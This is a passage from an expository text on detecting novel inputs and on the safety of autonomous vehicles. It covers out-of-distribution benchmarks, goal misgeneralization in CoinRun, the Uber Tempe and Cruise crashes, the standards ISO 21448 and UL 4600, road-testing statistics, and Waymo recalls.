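| CIFAR-10 | Softmax baseline | 88.0% / 48.2% | 90.7% / 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax baseline | 80.3% / 54.8% | 77.8% / 58.7% |
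| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 91.8% / 37.3% (CIFAR-100) | 100.0% / 0.0% (digits) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 84.2% / 60.1% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% / 0.01% (digits) |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | 84.2% / 60.9% (NINCO) | 96.7% / 18.2% (textures) |

The newer detector tells digits from photographs almost perfectly, but it still accepts more than a third of the novel images in every near test. CLIP may also have an advantage that the benchmark does not measure, because the huge collection of internet pictures it was trained on probably included many of the objects that these tests count as novel.

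The second row is an exception, since the baseline does slightly worse on the far sets than on the near ones. People sorted the sets by meaning, and a network's scores need not follow that order. Still, most of the progress since 2016 has been on far inputs. Hein and colleagues' retraining with noise also helped mainly on far inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC on house numbers, a far set, from 85.0 to 98.1 percent, while the AUROC on CIFAR-100, a near set, fell from 85.6 to 85.2 percent.

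The hardest of the common tests is SSB-hard, a set of classes that resemble those of ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares many detectors on it and on NINCO, a set of images that people checked for ImageNet objects. RMDS, one of the stronger detectors, measures the distance from the network's internal description of an image to the centre of the nearest class, then subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data. It has an AUROC of 87.3 percent on NINCO but only 72.9 percent on SSB-hard, where it accepts 84.5 percent of the novel images, compared with 95 percent for a detector that guessed. The average AUROC over the two sets is 73.5 percent for the softmax baseline, 73.6 for OpenMax, despite its proof about open space, and 80.1 for RMDS.

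Suppose that a robot uses a detector with the CLIP-based detector's error rates on NINCO, and that one picture in 1,000 is novel. Of 10,000 pictures, 10 are novel. The detector catches about four of them and also rejects about 500 familiar pictures. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real, as with the missile warnings, and a robot that stopped for each one would hardly move. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let through more of the novel pictures. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set a threshold that guarantees a chosen rate of false alarms on familiar data, but the guarantee does not cover how many novel inputs get through.

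A designer also cannot pick the top-ranked detector and expect it to do as well on another network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and eight test sets. The networks all had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, but with different training methods. The type of test set explained 34 percent of the variation in AUROC, with near sets the hardest. The particular combination of network and detector explained another 21 percent, more than either did separately. Several leading detectors worked best on the plain network that researchers usually use for development, and did worse on networks trained with newer techniques.

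Krumpl and colleagues found that classifiers got better at detecting novelty as their accuracy rose, but only up to the accuracy of the plain network, about 76 percent. Beyond that, contrary to what many researchers had assumed, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose. The study used one architecture, apart from a small check on another, so the turning point may differ for other networks.

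Krumpl and colleagues also found that the softmax baseline separated novel images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7 percent, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7 percent. The baseline therefore partly detects difficult images, whether or not they are novel. That may be good enough if the fallback is the same for novel and misclassified images. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7 percent in both comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors of this kind, or ones based on distances, for networks with unusual training.

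Recent gains on near inputs have been small. *RankOOD* (2025) reports the best result on one near benchmark, half a percentage point of AUROC above the strongest earlier method. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a change to the softmax baseline that produces large gains on far sets, especially textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard. Averaging over near and far sets can hide such a loss on the inputs that are hardest to detect. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), several existing detectors do well only on particular test sets.

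Another limitation of these benchmarks is that they count an image as novel if its class is not on the list of labels, whereas a situation is unanticipated only if the system has no suitable response to it. If the delivery robot raised an alarm for every unlabelled object it could safely steer round, the alarms would be a nuisance. Tests based on new classes also miss situations in which every object is familiar but the usual response is wrong.

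### From labels to actions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

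The researchers distinguished this from a failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. Here the agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them to reach the wrong place. It responded to a level with the coin in the middle as it had to every level in training, which counts as misassessment for a system without named classes.

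Success rates can conceal this. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, and it got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Many of the coins probably lay on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent could get them without looking for them.

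In every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same actions and the same reward, so the agent could not have learned from its training which goal was meant. Another million levels of the same kind would have fitted both goals equally well, just as more pictures of paths could not show how often the delivery robot would meet floodwater.

A detector of novel inputs would also have had difficulty here, because the coin, the walls and the enemies had all appeared in training and only their arrangement was new. The game generates its levels at random, so almost every level is arranged differently, and a detector sensitive enough to flag the moved coin might also flag harmless changes.

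*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied training. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. This is encouraging because a little variation was enough. But the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had set it up themselves. The designers of a car or a robot would have to find such coincidences in their own training data before they could vary them, and some may only become visible when the system acts on them.

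## Self-driving test cars and the search for unknown hazards, 2016 to 2022

Companies developing self-driving cars could not tell in advance which coincidences in their training data would matter, so they put test cars on public roads with a person at the wheel, and engineers corrected the software whenever it did something wrong. This method relied on the person stopping the car in time, and on the test cars encountering most of the dangerous surprises before the companies carried passengers with nobody at the wheel.

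### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then labelled her as follows:

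| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
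| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Every label except "other", which meant unknown, came with a typical goal. For a vehicle or a bicycle, that goal was generally to follow its lane. The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary.

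Whenever the label changed, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software had to start measuring her movement again each time. If she was walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second, she moved about 3.6 metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, roughly the width of a lane. Software that kept her earlier positions could have worked out that she was crossing, whatever label it gave her.

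The designers had also set the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a marked crossing. It could have predicted a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

Unlike a plain classifier, this software had a label for unknown objects, and its designers had set it to assume that such objects would stay still. That assumption is reasonable for a cardboard box but dangerous for a person. The repeated relabelling was a sign that the object fitted none of the classes well, but the software did not slow the car in response.

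When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could have avoided it only by braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second per second. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within the braking limit after the delay, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. This was the case here, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

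The delay and the braking limit both mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum would have reduced its speed at impact to

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or 18 miles an hour. The car's brakes could manage about 9 metres per second per second on that road, enough on paper to stop it in 21 metres. Both figures are optimistic, because they ignore the time the brakes need to reach full force, and Uber's software limited how fast that force could build up.

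The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but a British laboratory got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

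The driver had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Bainbridge had described this failure of vigilance in 1983. Uber itself had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months up to February 2018, even though it checked in-car video infrequently. In autumn 2017 it had nevertheless removed the second employee who sat beside the driver.

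Uber's staff already knew about the danger, so more test driving would probably not have revealed it. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers regularly met people crossing outside marked crossings, and Uber trained them for it. The situation was unanticipated only in the design of the software, which had no suitable response to it.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45 before the crash.

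In an earlier fatal crash, on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, a Tesla using the driver-assistance system Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across its path. Habib reported in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the car gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did nothing either. Tesla said the car's sensors had failed to make out the white trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on Autopilot, whose design let him stop paying attention for long periods. The agency said Autopilot had "functioned as designed", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘functioned as designed’ but ‘played a role’*.

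### Hazards without faults

Car makers already had a safety standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. It is based on the assumption that a car is safe if it works as specified. In the Tempe collision, the software reported no faults and worked as specified. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. It published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

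ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be either an inadequate specification, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign, or a technical limitation, such as a sensor whose range is too short. The weakness causes harm only when some feature of the situation, called a *triggering condition*, activates it. If an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway, the functional insufficiency is its poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. In Tempe, the specification did not provide for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and the triggering condition was a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road at such a place.

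The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers want to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. They first list the ways the vehicle could cause harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. Then they search the design for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, for instance with Leveson's STPA. Each discovery turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, which the engineers can make safe by changing the software, restricting where the car may operate, or arranging for a person to take over.

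Developers test the known scenarios directly. They search for unknown ones in real traffic and drive long distances to collect statistical evidence that the remaining hazards are rare enough. After release, the manufacturer has to monitor cars on the road and address any new hazards it finds.

Reducing the number of unknown scenarios does not necessarily reduce the danger by the same amount. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. For example, a team could remove 1,000 obscure hazards but leave one that kills people every month.

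ISO 21448 illustrates acceptable risk with an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. For example, if a country's drivers covered 600 billion kilometres a year and had 300,000 such collisions (invented figures), the limit would be one unnecessary braking per 2 million kilometres. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, note that this limit is strict because most unnecessary braking does not cause a collision. They add that it is also lenient because emergency braking systems fail to prevent many of the collisions that would justify having them.

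The standard leaves the choice of benchmark to the manufacturer. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sets no numerical limits for hazardous scenarios and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

### The safety case

In 2020, the American organization UL first published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that have no human driver to fall back on. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a *safety case*, which *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

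Uber might have claimed in a safety case that its car would not hit people who crossed away from marked crossings. It would then have needed evidence that the software could detect such people, predict their paths and brake in time. An assessor who asked for the evidence on prediction would have discovered that the software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a marked crossing.

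UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service to check whether the safety claims still hold. It sets no required number of test miles or maximum accident rate, so much depends on the assessor. An assessor could identify the right hazard and then accept an inadequate answer, as the specialists who reviewed Mars Polar Lander did.

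Deciding what counts as unsafe is also a problem. ISO 21448 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from the hazards it covers. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that such definitions fit crashes better than other losses. A self-driving car that stops to protect its passengers when it cannot handle a situation safely may block an ambulance and put other people in danger.

### How many miles would be enough

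Road testing seems to offer a simpler argument, that a car which has driven far enough without killing anyone must be safe. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far that would be. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If self-driving cars have a death rate of $F$ per mile, the probability that they drive $n$ miles without a death is

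$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

To be 95 percent confident that their rate is no worse than the human one, testers have to drive until a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death:

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate equaled that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would require 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

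More frequent events can be tested over a manageable distance. In the braking example, dividing three by the rate gives 6 million kilometres. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that their rate is no higher. But self-driving cars could have few minor crashes and still kill more people than human drivers do.

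*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which does not use the bell curve. It hardly affects the estimate of 8.8 billion, because the curve is a good approximation with 96 deaths.

Fleet size is now less of an obstacle. At Kalra and Paddock's pace, about 3,800 cars, the number in Waymo's recall of May 2026, would cover 275 million miles in four months, though no taxi sustains that pace. But a company with thousands of cars on the road has usually released them already. Engineers also keep changing the software as they learn, so some of the miles are evidence about a version no longer in use.

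### Many rare surprises

Kalra and Paddock asked how testers could measure a car's safety by driving it. Many developers also expected test driving to make the car safer, because engineers would fix each problem that appeared. Koopman (2018) used an invented example to show how this approach could fail, and the figures below extend that example.

Suppose a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The surprises might belong to 10 kinds, each appearing about once in 10 million miles, or to 100,000 kinds, each appearing about once in 100 billion miles. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so engineers cannot use it to determine which is true.

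After a billion miles, the car has encountered about 1,000 surprises. If there are 10 kinds of surprise, each has appeared about 100 times, and the engineers have had many chances to fix it. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 99 percent have never appeared. Fixing the roughly 1 percent that have appeared increases the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

In general, if there are $N$ equally common kinds, the share that has not yet appeared after $m$ million miles is about $e^{-m/N}$. If every fix works, the rate of surprises falls to the same fraction of what it was. For a billion miles this gives:

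| Kinds of surprise | Share of kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | Average distance between surprises after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | No kinds left |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0 | 22 billion miles |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 2.7 million miles |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 905 | 1.1 million miles |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 990 | 1.01 million miles |

In practice, some kinds of surprise are more common than others. If 10 common kinds accounted for half the surprises and 100,000 rare kinds for the other half, the engineers would soon fix the common kinds and double the distance between surprises to 2 million miles. After that they would make almost no progress, however much they drove. Koopman calls a distribution with very many rare kinds *heavy-tailed*, and the point where progress stalls a ceiling. The early improvement could mislead a company into expecting progress to continue at the same rate.

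In the slides, Koopman put a question mark after his suggestion that real traffic has such a distribution. The example shows that a heavy tail would make the method fail, but we need evidence from the road to show that real traffic has one.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Engineers can get some of this evidence from their own records, with a method that Alan Turing devised while breaking German codes in the Second World War and that his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If a fleet has met $n$ surprises in total, and $n_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

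$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

This is because a recorded surprise, had it come last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the records. That is true of $n_1$ of the $n$ surprises, so the probability that the next surprise is new should be about $n_1/n$.

In the table, $n$ is about 1,000. With 100,000 kinds, 990 have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 99 percent. With 1,000 kinds, the estimate is 37 percent, which matches the share of kinds that have not yet appeared. With 10 kinds, none has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The engineers can calculate the estimate without knowing how many kinds there are.

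For the estimate to work, engineers have to keep counting repeats of a problem after they fix it, or every kind will seem to have appeared only once. They also have to decide which problems are of the same kind. If they count a flooded road by day and a flooded road at night as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate applies only to driving like that already recorded, so a company that expands from Phoenix to a city with snow cannot rely on it there. It also gives the chance of a new surprise but not how harmful the surprise would be.

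### Replies to the heavy-tail argument

Engineers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen, but only events they have thought of and whose frequency they can estimate. If a lorry drops its load in front of a car once in 10 million miles, they can make it happen in every simulated mile and divide the resulting crash rate by 10 million. They also have to simulate what the car's sensors would detect, and *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes realistic sensor models as highly complex and requiring a lot of computing power. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash avoided this difficulty by assuming ideal sensors, but Uber's software had failed mainly because it kept changing its label for what its sensors detected.

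In a study funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing road testing. They found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Companies can also collect scenarios from recorded traffic and accidents in a shared database, so that each learns of hazards the others have found. This would speed up the search but might not finish it. If there were 100,000 equally rare kinds of hazard, ten companies that had each driven a billion miles would together have seen fewer than 10 percent of them.

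A better objection to the heavy-tail example is that it should be based on the number of different responses needed, rather than the number of kinds of surprise. One response can suit many unfamiliar objects, as with the delivery robot and the wardrobe, so one general fix might deal with thousands of rare kinds. Uber's decision to keep an object's earlier positions should help with anything that moves across the road and is hard to label. Human drivers also meet rare surprises, and they cope with most of them after far less than a billion miles of practice.

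Koopman accepts part of this. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that generalizing from recorded data to classes of unusual situations would help. But he has also given examples in which the right response to familiar things depends on how they are combined. In one, from *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), a person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car trained on people, poles and stop signs separately may not have learned the difference.

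He adds that retraining does not always correct a mistake, and speculates that this may be a weakness of systems in which a single network learns to turn sensor data into steering. The table above assumes that every fix works, which is too favourable to road testing.

His argument is weaker where he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and counts any mistake made without an equipment defect as one, because then no failure could count against his view. Engineers could test it better by grouping surprises by the change each one required and applying the Good-Turing estimate to the groups. The heavy tail would matter for safety if most new surprises needed a change that no earlier one had needed. If earlier changes covered most of them, the objection about general responses would be right.

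Koopman expects companies to take years to catch enough rare cases, if they ever do. He therefore wants a car to detect when it has met something unexpected, so that it can get help from a person.

### What the standards require in 2026

The first edition of ISO 21448 was still current in June 2026, though ISO had marked it for revision in October 2025 (ISO, 2022). Manufacturers who follow it must analyse hazards, set and justify a limit for the remaining risk, test known scenarios, give evidence that the risk from unknown ones stays within that limit, and monitor their cars after release. UL 4600 requires them to collect such evidence in a safety case and keep it up to date. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

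Neither standard sets a fixed distance for test driving, and Betschinske and colleagues found no consensus on how much is needed. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars able to drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over need about as much real-world testing as the best driver-assistance systems. If engineers calculated the distance for such cars as they do for driver assistance, it would be too long to drive. Manufacturers therefore release cars before road testing alone can show that deaths from unknown hazards are rare enough, and must keep looking for those hazards while the cars carry passengers.

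## Driverless taxis in public service, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Uber had relied on its driver in Tempe to brake when the software failed. These cars instead had a fallback, usually pulling over or stopping, and a data link to staff in a control centre. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road while carrying out its fallback.

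### The Cruise crash, second by second

At 9.29 that evening an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the kerb, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal, and both cars drove towards her. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines in their reports, and the table below follows that version. Time zero is when the Cruise car hit the woman.

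| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing. The Cruise car is moving at 5.5 miles an hour |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's. The Cruise car has reached 13.5 miles an hour |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software drops its track of her |
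| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.3 | The software labels her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 miles an hour |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the software classes the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
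| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The software detects the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Less than a second after the impact it lost track of her, and from then on it labelled her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead. Its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified object there as a possible person, which was safer than Uber's assumption that such objects would stay still.

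After the impact, the software had to classify the collision using its tracks of nearby objects from just before. By then the woman was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. This contributed to the software's wrong estimate of her position, and it recorded a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

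As the car dragged the woman forward at up to 7.7 miles an hour, a wheel-slip check detected that the software could no longer control the car's movement properly. The software switched to a degraded mode and stopped the car. It never recognised a person, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Without the check, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. The check helped because it did not have to identify what was wrong, but it took two seconds to take effect, and the car took three more to stop.

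### Why the minimal risk condition failed

Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's cars reached this condition by pulling over after many collisions and by staying where they were after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software therefore had to classify the collision correctly to choose a safe fallback, but it had misclassified the collision. A single fallback, such as "stop and wait for a person", would not have depended on the classification.

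A designer could choose between moving and waiting by comparing the harm each might do. Let $W$ be the harm from leaving the car in the lane, $D$ the harm from moving it with somebody underneath, and $p$ the probability that somebody is there. Moving is better only when

$$pD < W, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{W}{D}$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute (an invented figure), the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. Cruise's car had just hit an object that its software classified as possibly a person, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low. The car still began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping.

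$W$ can be large. A stationary car can block a fire engine, and a car on a railway crossing or a fast road may be in more danger if it stays. San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about driverless cars blocking emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. He recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for a remote operator, and that it not move until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone who might be underneath. A short wait keeps $W$ low in most places and gives the operator time to check the scene.

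### Exponent's account and Koopman's criticisms

Exponent found no failed hardware or software. According to Cruise's early 2024 summary of Exponent's findings, the car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. The car then hit her because the Nissan launched her into its path, and it pulled forward because the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. A map error contributed, since the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

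Koopman takes most of his facts from Exponent's report but draws harsher conclusions. He points out that the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was on the crossing, in the car's lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect a pedestrian on a crossing. The software had also predicted, 1.9 seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, that the two would follow paths consistent with a collision, but its designers had not programmed it to check for collisions between other road users.

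He also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, Exponent treats it as a machine that can rely on its predictions, but when the car brakes late, Exponent compares it with a human driver, who could not have reacted in time either.

Exponent itself calculated that the car could have avoided the woman by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough check supports this. The car was moving at 8.2 metres per second and she was 6.6 metres away. If the brakes took a quarter of a second to act, the car had about 4.5 metres left and needed to slow by

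$$\frac{8.2^2}{2 \times 4.5} \approx 7.5 \text{ metres per second every second}$$

That is hard braking, but Uber's Volvo could have managed it in Tempe. A human driver would probably have hit her, as Exponent says. But companies promote driverless cars partly for their fast reactions, so it is fair to ask why this one did not brake half a second earlier.

Koopman's argument is strongest on the pullover. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman adds that maps will always contain errors, so a design that is safe only with a correct map is inadequate. He classes the crash as a functional insufficiency. His account relies on reports that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, so some details could still change.

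Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and updated the part that detects collisions. It said that with the update, the car in the 2 October collision would have stayed where it was. Cruise also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would take between three and a half months and three years to have such a collision, so testing can easily miss this kind of fault.

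Nobody found out how well the update would have worked in public service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business.

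Koopman argues that Cruise lost its service mainly because of what it left out of its account afterwards. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met state and federal regulators on 3 October, but nobody pointed it out at those meetings. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but poor internet connections interfered in three meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to deceive. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Regulators depend heavily on operators to tell them about new hazards, so an incomplete account can delay repairs at other companies too.

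### Hazards that the software did not recognise

Waymo continued to expand, and its recalls are the fullest public record of how driverless taxis fail in unusual situations. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, since the company owns the cars and can install it remotely.

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said in February 2024 that its software had predicted the wrong path for the pickup because it was facing one way and moving another. The software had detected the pickup but treated it as if it were moving under its own power. The second collision illustrates Scharre's point about weapons, that copies of one program make the same mistake in the same circumstances. Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars.

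In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*.

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the recall filing on the car-news site AutoSpies. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

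As in the Uber and Cruise crashes, earlier data would have helped the car more than its latest reading. An officer's order to stop still applies when a lorry hides the officer, and a person who disappears next to a car is probably still there. Designers have to decide how long each kind of information stays valid and what should cancel it, because a car that kept every old reading could wait indefinitely for an officer who had left, blocking the junction.

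In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). This sounds like another failure of recognition, though a car could also detect smoke correctly but respond badly. NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how driverless cars behave in emergencies.

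### Hazards that the software recognised but handled badly

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 shows that better detection is not always enough. In the accident that prompted it, in San Antonio on 20 April, the car detected the water but only slowed down. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

Slowing down is a poor compromise when the software cannot tell how deep the water is. The car could have driven through a puddle at almost any speed, but it had to stop for a flood. Driving slowly into deep water takes longer and still loses the car. Designers should therefore not assume that a response halfway between two good ones is also good. The defect concerned only faster roads, perhaps because a car that stops there is more likely to be hit from behind.

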